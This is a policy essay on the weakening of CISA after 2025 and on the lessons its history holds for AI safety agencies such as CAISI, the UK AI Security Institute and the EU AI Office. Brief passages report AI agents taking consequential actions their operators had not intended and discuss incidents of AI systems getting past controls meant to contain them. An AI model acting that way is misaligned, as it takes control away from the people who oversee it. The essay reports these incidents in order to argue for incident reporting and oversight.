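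Congress probably can't protect CISA's director from dismissal. In Seila Law v. CFPB (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks and lenders, without giving a reason. A year later it applied the same rule to the head of a housing finance agency. Congress could try replacing CISA's director with a commission of several members, but that would be a clumsy way to run an agency that sometimes has to order software removed from federal networks within hours.

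A fixed term is easier to enact but doesn't stop a dismissal. TSA's administrator has a five-year term. David Pekoske, whom Trump first appointed in 2017 and Biden kept on, was partway through his second when the new administration removed him on 20 January 2025.

With its own income, CISA could have kept its staff at work through the shutdowns of fiscal 2026. But a lack of money doesn't explain its staff losses, because by March 2026 the agency had hundreds fewer employees than even the administration's budget request would have paid for. If CISA had been outside DHS, the secretary could not have moved its employees to immigration work, but forced reassignments made up only a small share of the departures, by CISA's count.

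Writing programs into law would have made more difference. A statute requires CISA to keep a cybersecurity coordinator in every state, and the administration's 2027 budget request would give those coordinators 50 assistants. No statute required the ten regional election advisers, the agreement that paid for the MS-ISAC, or the council where companies spoke to officials in private, and the administration ended all three in 2025. It may have liked the coordinators better, but it would have needed Congress to get rid of them. The law also has to be permanent; CISA's chemical program ended when the law authorizing it expired.

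### The board that lost all its members in a day

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection than CISA's own programs. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden signed an executive order directing DHS to create it. Its job was to investigate major cyber incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. About 15 officials and industry experts served on it part-time, with support from CISA.

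The board had no power to compel witnesses, but it could embarrass a powerful company. In April 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft, whose mistakes had allowed Chinese hackers to read the email of senior American officials. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

Late in 2024 the board began to investigate Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against phone companies. On 20 January 2025 Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary of homeland security, dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees. That left the board with no members, and the inquiry stopped. Huffman did not have to repeal a law or explain why this investigation should end. Because his order applied to all the committees, it isn't good evidence that the administration wanted to protect the phone companies or hide anything about the hack.

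The board had weaknesses. Some members worked for companies that competed with the firms under review or sold security products to their customers, and critics had called for full-time investigators. A new administration could reasonably have appointed different people. In 2023, Biden's DHS asked Congress to write the board into law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not.

Like CISA, the NTSB is non-regulatory. It can recommend safety measures but can't order an airline to adopt them. Unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, it has a permanent staff, subpoena power and a statute that makes it independent. In May 2025 Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, even though the law allows the president to remove members only for cause. The statute didn't save Brown's job, but the other members and the staff kept working, and continued to investigate the collision near Washington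 that had killed 67 people that January. Unlike CISA, however, the NTSB had not been accused of helping to steal an election.

### Two years of acting directors

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. A president can change an agency's direction through acting officials without Congress's approval, and an acting director paused CISA's election work within weeks of Trump's return. But senators were mainly responsible for the first year of the vacancy, so it was not simply a White House plan.

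In March 2025 Trump nominated Sean Plankey, a former cybersecurity official at the Energy Department. The Senate Homeland Security Committee approved him by nine votes to six on 30 July, despite some Democrats' objections to his views on election security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Pick Advances as Lawmakers Debate Agency's Future* (2025). Individual senators then stalled his nomination with holds. The Senate can still confirm a nominee who is subject to a hold, but it loses the unanimous consent it uses to move quickly and must spend time on debate and votes, as Senator Ron Wyden's office explained in *Wyden Places Hold on Top Cybersecurity Nominee*.

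The senators wanted different things:

- Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted CISA to publish an unclassified 2022 report on the security of American phone networks. His staff had read it at the agency's office in 2023, but CISA had refused to release it, he wrote in *Objection to Proceeding to the Nomination of Sean Plankey*.
- Ted Budd and Thom Tillis, both North Carolina Republicans, wanted disaster relief money for their state.
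- Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, objected to a Coast Guard contract, as Friedman (2025), in *CISA nominee Plankey still faces hurdles*, reported.

Only Wyden's demand involved CISA. The agency promised in July 2025 to release the phone report, but CyberScoop reported in December that the agency still had not released it.

An earlier nominee for CISA director also faced an unrelated hold. The Washington Times (2021) reported that in June 2021 Scott said he would hold all nominations, including Easterly's, until President Biden visited the border, although he "clearly" supported her. The Senate confirmed her the following month.

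Plankey had wide support among cybersecurity companies. They and DHS pressed the Senate to confirm him before his nomination expired at the end of 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS, cyber industry mobilize to get CISA director nominee confirmed* (2025). His best chance was a large package of nominees that December, but the Senate left him out of it. Trump nominated him again in January 2026. Tillis then said he would block every DHS nominee until DHS Secretary Kristi Noem appeared before senators, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Renominates Sean Plankey for CISA Chief*. Plankey withdrew in April.

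The White House caused the next delay. Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, said in June that a new nominee was coming soon, but Trump did not name one until November. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, that he suspected White House aides had "no appetite" for mentioning CISA to the president. He called this a gut reaction, but it would explain why the job stayed empty despite having so many willing supporters.

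Madhu Gottumukkala left as acting director in February 2026, after the ChatGPT episode. News organizations had also reported that he failed a polygraph test, though DHS disputed what kind of polygraph it was (GovExec, 2025), and that he tried to dismiss CISA's chief information officer. A senior DHS official praised him for taking on a "woke, weaponized, and bloated bureaucracy", MeriTalk reported, and the department gave him another job.

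His replacement, Nick Andersen, has been much more popular. Both the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee praised him to Starks, and a former DHS official said morale had recovered. An acting director can evidently run the agency well, but Montgomery argued that a confirmed one has more weight in disputes with other agencies and the White House.

### How the 210-day limit works

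The Federal Vacancies Reform Act normally allows acting officials to fill a Senate-confirmed post for 210 days. The limit applies to the vacancy, so replacing one acting director with another does not extend it. The limit is suspended while a nomination is before the Senate, and a new 210-day period begins if the Senate returns the nomination or the president withdraws it.

This is how Andersen could still be acting director in early November, more than eight months after he took over. Plankey's second nomination was pending in the Senate when Andersen started, and its withdrawal in April began a new period that ended in November.

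Montgomery thought that another nomination would again extend Andersen's time in the acting role. The law may not allow that, because it extends an acting official's time only for "a first or second nomination", and Plankey's two nominations could count as the first and second. If so, the third nomination, which Trump sent to the Senate on 9 November, did not extend Andersen's time.

The limit is also easy to get around. Several people told Starks that the administration was considering a new title for Andersen, "senior official performing the duties of" the director. The Vacancies Act requires a confirmed or lawfully acting director only for duties that the law reserves for the director alone, so someone with a different title can do nearly everything else. The limit therefore puts little pressure on a president who is content to leave the post vacant.

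### LoSapio's hearing and the 2020 question

Trump's new choice was Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data analytics company that works for many government agencies. At his hearing on 19 November 2026, he compared CISA to the 911 emergency line but gave few details about how he would rebuild it, according to *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026).

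Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked LoSapio who had won the 2020 election. He repeatedly declined to answer, saying his only involvement had been voting for president. Blumenthal then asked whether there had been an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters broke into the building as Congress met to certify Biden's victory. "No, I don't believe there was an attack," LoSapio replied, according to Matishak. Blumenthal told him he was disqualified.

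These questions are relevant to the job because, if a future president claimed that hackers had changed the result of an election, CISA's director would have to say whether there was any evidence, at the risk of dismissal. LoSapio's answers don't prove that he would give in to pressure. Christopher Krebs was also a Trump appointee, and he contradicted Trump when it mattered. But a nominee may lose the president's support by saying plainly that Biden won, or the Senate's by refusing to say so. It is therefore hard to find someone who can be confirmed and then trusted by election officials of both parties.

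Wyden and Tillis both said they would place holds on the nomination. On 21 November it was uncertain whether the committee would vote before the current Congress ended, according to The Dispute Index's *CISA nominee LoSapio says Jan. 6 was not an attack; senators react* (2026). If the Senate doesn't confirm LoSapio by early January 2027, Trump will have to renominate him or choose someone else, and the nomination will go to a Senate that Democrats will by then control. Tillis's objection this time is about the nominee's own answers, so the White House can't remove it by releasing disaster money.

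### Regulators also lost leaders and staff

If CISA suffered because it couldn't give orders to companies, agencies with that power should have fared better. The table compares what happened after January 2025 to several such agencies and to two other non-regulatory bodies.

| Body | Can it bind private companies? | Main legal protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Only in narrow cases | None for its director | Lost about a third of its staff |
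| CFPB | Yes | Its own funding | Trump dismissed its director; the new leadership halted most work |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Commissioners removable only for cause | Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners |
| TSA | Yes | Five-year term for its administrator | The administration removed the administrator |
| NTSB | No | Independent by statute; members removable only for cause | Trump dismissed one member; investigations continued |
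| UK National Cyber Security Centre | No | None of its own | No comparable purge or cut |

The CFPB is the hardest case to reconcile with the theory that regulatory power protects an agency. It can write rules for lenders, inspect them and take them to court. It also gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 Trump dismissed its director, Rohit Chopra. Within days Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting head, told staff to stop nearly all work, and informed the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. The independent funding gave little protection because the bureau's head has to request it. In July Congress cut the limit on that funding by almost half.

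The law did slow the CFPB's decline. In April 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees. A staff union had already sued, and a federal judge had found that the administration was trying to shut down a bureau that only Congress could abolish. Court orders prevented the mass layoff that year. By contrast, most of the people who left CISA had accepted offers to leave, so they had far less to sue about.

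This comparison shows that binding powers and separate funding are not enough to protect an agency. It can't show that they are useless, because many banks and Republicans had strongly opposed the CFPB since Congress created it in 2010, largely over its powers. If CISA had been able to fine utilities and software companies, some of the industry groups that lobbied for Plankey might have welcomed the cuts.

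The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is a better test of protection from dismissal. In March 2025 Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the misconduct that the law requires for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, relying on a 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld the protection. On 22 September 2025, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let her dismissal stand while it considered the case. The Court's final judgment determines what protection Congress can give future commissioners. For CISA, the September order is enough to show the limits of such protection, because it kept Slaughter out of office for as long as the case lasted.

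Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which writes security rules for nuclear plants, while CISA can only help coordinate their security. Regulators also lost staff. The Environmental Protection Agency, which can penalize polluters, announced in July 2025 that its workforce had fallen from 16,155 to 12,448, almost a quarter.

Regulators still had one advantage, because a rule stays in force after the people who wrote it leave, until someone formally repeals it. TSA's pipeline directives still bound companies after the agency lost its administrator. When CISA removes an adviser who visited county election offices, the visits stop at once. But a rule that nobody enforces gradually loses its effect, so this advantage may shrink over several years.

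### The British center

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre does much the same work as CISA and has even fewer formal powers. Since 2016 it has published advice, helped victims of major attacks and warned companies about threats, while separate regulators set and enforce the rules. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and has no founding statute. Ministers could reorganize it without much difficulty.

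The center has nonetheless kept the same basic role under several prime ministers and through the change of governing party in 2024. So a cybersecurity agency can lack both regulatory power and legal independence without becoming a political target.

It is harder to say why. British prime ministers replace far fewer officials than American presidents do, and being part of an intelligence agency gives the center some protection from daily politics. British voters mark paper ballots that people count by hand, so a losing candidate has no voting machines to blame, and no prime minister has asked the center to confirm that hackers stole an election.

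Britain also gave the job of monitoring false posts to another body, the Counter Disinformation Unit, then in the culture department. The unit reported posts to social media companies, and campaigners and members of Parliament accused it of watching critics of the government's Covid policy. The cyber center largely escaped that criticism. Keeping cybersecurity separate from monitoring posts may have protected the center, though one country's experience isn't enough to distinguish the effect of that separation from the effects of the other differences.

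### Why CISA in particular?

CISA had no general power to regulate private companies in either 2021 or 2025, yet its staff grew rapidly until 2024. The lack of regulatory power therefore can't by itself explain why the agency grew under one president and shrank under the next. It could still have made CISA easier to cut once someone wanted to, so the other explanations need testing against the same record.

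The simplest explanation is that the administration was cutting almost everything. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025. At that rate, CISA would have lost about 340 of the 3,395 employees it had in September 2024. By March 2026 it had lost 1,110. On a crude count, the general cuts account for perhaps a third of CISA's losses. Part of the rest may have nothing to do with politics, since cybersecurity specialists can easily find private jobs and so had more reason than most federal employees to accept a buyout.

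The 2020 election dispute gave the administration a motive to treat CISA worse than other agencies, and Trump's memorandum against Krebs is direct evidence of his anger. But severe treatment did not require a grudge. The administration also closed the US Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid and played no part in the dispute. The dispute explains which work was cut first and why the White House was slow to find a director better than it explains how many people left.

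CISA's contact with political speech is hard to separate from the 2020 dispute, because Trump and his allies treat them as a single complaint. Other agencies provide a partial test. In February 2025, the same month CISA put its election team on leave, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had warned social media companies about foreign propaganda. The FBI's power to arrest people and its director's ten-year term did not prevent this. In April, the State Department closed what remained of its own counter-propaganda office. Work on false information was vulnerable across the government, so more authority over pipelines or hospitals would probably not have protected CISA's work in that area.

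CISA's supporters were also politically weak. Companies, state officials and members of both parties defended the agency, and Congress rejected almost half of the budget cut Trump proposed for 2026. But the industry campaign to get Plankey confirmed could not overcome a few senators with unrelated demands. Most people who benefit from CISA's work, such as customers of a water company that keeps its pumps running because of a warning, never know it and so have no reason to call their senator.

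The National Weather Service shows how much public visibility can matter. Like CISA, it is a non-regulatory service inside a cabinet department, and it lost more than 500 employees in early 2025. By August it had permission to hire up to 450 people, while CISA waited until the end of March 2026 for permission to fill 329 critical posts. Voters notice a missing forecast much more easily than a missing vulnerability scan. The two agencies' circumstances also differed, because floods in Texas had killed more than 130 people in July 2025 and drawn attention to weather forecasting.

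Regulatory power might have strengthened CISA's position indirectly, because companies that have spent money to meet a rule sometimes defend it. Repeal would help competitors that spent nothing. There is little sign of this so far in cybersecurity, where the largest industry groups have mostly asked for fewer requirements. The evidence suggests that the 2020 dispute, political speech and the general cuts explain what happened to CISA better than its lack of regulatory power does.

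### What a different law could have saved

A better-designed law would have protected CISA's programs more easily than its workforce. Congress could have required the agency to fund the MS-ISAC, keep election advisers in every region and support a permanent review board with its own investigators. The administration would then have needed Congress to change the law before it could lawfully end these programs, and a state or company that lost a required service might have had grounds to sue.

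Congress could also have put its 2026 instructions on election security in the text of the spending law instead of the accompanying statement, at no extra cost. A determined administration could still have delayed carrying them out, but it would have been breaking the law.

Buyouts are much harder to prevent. Congress could set a minimum staff size for CISA or bar it from offering buyouts in certain jobs, but it can't make a malware analyst stay at an agency that its own political leaders call bloated and weaponized. A minimum would at least push the administration to recruit replacements sooner.

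GAO, the congressional audit office, has the firmest protection in Washington. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. CISA could not copy this design, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions, such as giving orders to federal departments. Even GAO depends on the president to nominate its leader. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) page lists Trump's choice for Comptroller General, Eric Ueland, at the same hearing where LoSapio refused to say who won the 2020 election. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he will lead the office that House Democrats have asked to investigate the cuts at CISA.

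Independence would also make CISA less accountable to voters. They choose a president partly to change what agencies do, and a new administration should be able to end a program it thinks is harmful or wasteful. People who believe that CISA suppressed lawful speech would hardly feel safer if no elected official could dismiss its director. Congress could reduce that worry by protecting the technical services and keeping CISA out of disputes about what Americans post online. Keeping it out of an argument over whether someone hacked a voting machine would be much harder, because CISA exists to answer such questions.

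## What does CISA's record suggest for AI safety agencies?

An AI safety agency is a government body that tests or oversees the most advanced AI models to find out whether the models could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The United States and the United Kingdom announced the first two in November 2023. Like CISA, both depend on the cooperation of companies they can't command, but the European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers.

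People who want a stronger American AI safety agency have argued mainly from that agency's own short history, so applying CISA's record to it is an inference. It is a reasonable one to try because both agencies answer to the same president and Congress.

### Three AI agencies beside CISA

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is still best known as CAISI.

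| | CISA | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2018 Act of Congress | Commerce Department decision; no statute | Ministers' decision; no statute | European Commission decision; powers come from the EU's AI Act |
| Power to compel companies | Narrow | None | None | Can demand information, order changes and seek fines |
| Access to unreleased models | None of its own | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand access to models on the EU market |
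| Yearly budget | $2.605 billion | $10 million, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | 2,285 in March 2026 | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Political history | A target since the 2020 election | Two changes of name; no permanent director | Kept by three prime ministers from two parties | Pressure from industry and Washington to soften the AI Act |

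The British institute's budget is an estimate from two comparisons with CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts $15 million for CAISI, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and puts the British budget at almost six times that, or just under $90 million. CISA spends about 30 times as much as the British institute.

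### How the American institute became CAISI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later his administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, signed agreements with the institute to let its staff test major new models before and after release. The institute could report a problem to the companies but could not stop a release.

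Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and its staff did not join the American delegation to an international AI summit in Paris that month. News organizations reported that the government would also fire probationary employees at the institute, as it had at CISA.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it a new mandate. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would keep testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements. It would also assess foreign competitors' AI and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Unlike CISA's election program, the institute survived a change of president,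 because the new administration found a use for it.

CAISI's position became much weaker in 2026. Transformer reported that the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took on the job as well (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

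The latest name change fits an order that Trump signed on 29 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" to mark an era of "Super Intelligence". Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

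CAISI still has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But other officials made the decision when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, and that its findings had little influence on the decision. So the federal government could compel an AI developer, but not through the agency that knew most about the models. CISA was in much the same position after the Colonial attack, when TSA gave the orders.

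### The British institute's influence and its limits

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, how fast their technology was advancing. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised "even them". He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders. Labour kept it after winning power in 2024 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

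Britain's AI Security Institute has no more power over companies than CAISI does, but it has been more useful to them and to its own government. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety report on GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser.

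The government uses the AI Security Institute's results in public. In a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited its finding that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems.

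Access to models is the weak point. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If that's right, even a respected and comparatively well-funded tester can be denied the model it most needs to test. In October the government said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, but it didn't say which models.

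Ministers could ask Parliament to make testing compulsory. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that they have not decided how far to go. Burnham supports an international principle that humans must always keep control of AI, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

### The EU AI Office can give orders

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in early 2024. The office's most important powers come from the EU's AI Act, which covers "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. The Act's rules for these models have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

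The Commission can now demand documents from a developer and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

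The law is strictest about models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Even so, the office began with cooperation. Most large developers signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that explains how to comply with the law. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. After four months, it's too early to know how firmly the Commission will treat companies that fall short. The Commission took two years to fine the social media company X under a different EU law.

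### Put the agency in a statute

In 2025 the administration ended several CISA programs that no statute required, but it did not eliminate the state coordinator positions, which are set in law. An AI agency without a statute has as little protection as the canceled programs had.

Several authors have made this argument about CAISI on other grounds. Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* described the institute as "hindered by limited resources and lack of formal authorization by Congress", because it was created by an administrative change within an agency. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged the Trump administration to make the institute permanent. Transformer argued that a statute would protect CAISI from a hostile administration and help it recruit.

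A bill to do this has support in both parties. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also authorize $20 million a year until 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill does not appear to have reached the House floor, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

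But CISA had a statute and still lost a third of its staff. The administration weakened CAISI without abolishing it, by removing a director, stopping its reports and drawing its officials toward the White House. A law that merely said CAISI shall exist would have prevented none of that. A weak statute could make things worse by fixing the agency at the wrong size. The committee's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap and raising the funding to $100 million, then withdrew both amendments because the right numbers weren't yet clear.

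The British institute has thrived without a statute, which suggests that a stable political consensus can substitute for one, but the United States lacks that consensus. An American law would be most useful if it copied the provision that protected CISA's coordinators and named specific duties, such as testing each major model and keeping a team for biological risks. An administration could still perform those duties badly, but it would need Congress to end them.

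### Keep technical tests away from judgments about speech

CISA's critics treated its help for election offices and its handling of complaints about Americans' posts as one program, and the administration ended both. This suggests that the people who check whether an AI model can help make a weapon should not also judge whether its political answers are fair.

Britain adopted much the same rule. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Brookings suggested that the new name might also signal a shift from fears of human extinction to more immediate dangers, such as weapons and hacking. A narrower remit gives politicians fewer reasons to attack the institute.

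CAISI has taken on some work of the kind that got CISA into trouble. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. That September CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. CISA's work on false information also began with a foreign target. Few Americans will object to a test for Chinese propaganda, but a later administration could use the same method to test which American party's claims a model repeats.

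The AI Office faces a different problem because it belongs to the Commission department that also enforces the EU's social media law. When the Commission was about to fine X under that law in December 2025, Vice President JD Vance portrayed the penalty as punishment for refusing to censor. The Commission's stated reasons included misleading verification badges and researchers' poor access to data. A developer resisting a safety order from the AI Office could win sympathy in Washington by portraying the order as censorship too.

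An agency may be unable to keep the two subjects completely apart, because most AI models produce speech. The EU's code of practice lists "harmful manipulation" among the serious risks that developers must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that could change millions of people's minds without their noticing would be dangerous, and some public body should know about it. An agency can reduce the political risk by measuring how persuasive a model is without judging which opinions are true.

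Separating technical work from decisions about speech also has a limited effect. CISA's director lost his job over voting machines, a technical subject well within the agency's expertise. Burns lost his job at CAISI after four days, before he could have made any decision about speech.

### Seek mandatory incident reporting early

CISA still has no reporting rule in force more than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA. If an AI agency waits for an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline before asking for reports, it could spend several more years without them.

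Narayan told Parliament about several cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute reported such incidents. This openness is encouraging, but the reports don't show how many incidents other developers kept private.

The rules vary widely:

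- **European Union.** Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office.
- **United Kingdom.** The government is considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through its cybersecurity bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).
- **California.** Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.
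- **US federal government.** There is no general duty. A Senate bill from members of both parties would have the Pentagon write reporting requirements for its large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described.

Biden's 2023 order set a broader, federal requirement, using a defense production law to make developers tell the government about their largest models and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan could end California's duty too, since it would override some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The effect would depend on which state laws the final text covered and what federal safety rules replaced them.

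Voluntary sharing has also been slow to start. In 2025 the White House ordered the creation of a center for organizations to share information about threats to AI security. In February 2026 it was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nick Andersen, then CISA's cybersecurity chief, in Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

A reporting rule for AI should be easier to write than CIRCIA's, which has to cover 16 very different sectors, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. Congress could define those companies in the law, which would leave much less to argue about afterwards.

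An "incident" is harder to define for AI than for cybersecurity. An operator knows when criminals have encrypted its computers, but it is less clear whether a developer should report an agent that ignores an instruction during a laboratory test, which may happen many times a day. If every such case must be reported, CAISI's small staff will receive more reports than it can handle. Developers might also respond to a broad rule by testing less, so that they find less bad behavior to report.

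This is a good reason to start with a narrow reporting duty. A first rule could cover only incidents in which an AI system caused harm outside the developer's network or got past controls meant to contain it. The agency could correct the rule later, as TSA did with its pipeline directives. Congress could also borrow a protection from CIRCIA, which bars the government from using a company's report as evidence against it. That protection would be a bigger concession for AI, because the company reporting the incident may also have caused it.

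### Leaders and money that outlast a president

Neither CISA nor CAISI has had steady leadership. CISA's director needs Senate confirmation, and by November 2026 the agency had gone almost two years without a confirmed director. CAISI's director doesn't need confirmation, so the White House could install one quickly and also remove one within a week.

Money is a more urgent problem for CAISI than it was for CISA, which lost people much faster than funding. Transformer reports that the House bill's $20 million was the most a procedural ceiling allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let CAISI do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better". Obernolte's $100 million would have given CAISI slightly more funding than its British counterpart.

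But extra money would not have kept Burns in his job or CAISI's reports public. Congress could give the director a fixed term, but TSA's experience shows that an administration can ignore one. Congress has better ways to protect the staff below the director, such as higher pay for technical experts and a ban on moving them to other work without notice.

An AI agency may also benefit from being close to the country's leader. Some people told ABC News that reporting to the White House might bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The British example lends some support to the argument for closeness, since Leung's role as the prime minister's adviser probably helps explain why ministers listen to the institute.

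How dangerous that closeness is depends largely on whether findings are published, because outsiders can't tell whether a tester has stayed honest if officials can suppress what it finds. Burnham's office released a letter in which the institute told him that current safety methods might fail. But CAISI's assessments have been secret since June, and members of Congress began asking why in August. CISA likewise withheld its report on phone networks and its review of its own election work.

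Another inference from CISA's record is that Congress should require CAISI to publish at least a summary of each assessment by a set date. Full reports could reveal instructions for making weapons or a developer's trade secrets, and developers that can refuse testing might do so if they expected to be embarrassed. A short summary of what CAISI tested and whether it found a serious danger would avoid most of these problems.

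Insulating an agency from politics may also make it hard for anyone to question. In September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay did little harm because the institute has no power over companies, but such delays would be much more serious at an agency that could block a product worth billions.

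### Allies in both parties and in industry

CISA's supporters in both parties and in industry limited the cut to its budget but could not get a director confirmed. Such support would therefore help an AI safety agency, but it is a weak defense against a determined president or a single stubborn senator.

CAISI's support looks similar. Its bill passed committee with no votes against, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing, ABC News reported. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published her own plan for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The political base is broader still in Britain, where de Zoete, who runs the institute under a Labour government, previously advised Sunak on AI.

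Supporters can lose a popular measure by tying it to an unpopular one. The Obernolte–Trahan draft combined a statute for CAISI with limits on state AI laws. Transformer reported that the limits were broad enough to lose the support of most Democrats and leave the bill almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The draft would also have extended the 2015 information-sharing law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but a separate dispute over social media was already holding up that extension. A separate bill that covered little besides CAISI passed committee easily.

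The part of this lesson about industry support is more doubtful. Business groups welcomed a CISA without new powers, and AI developers may likewise support an agency because it can't stop them from releasing a model. That support could disappear once the agency has that power. A testing agency that needs developers' goodwill to get access to their models will also find it awkward to publish a harsh report.

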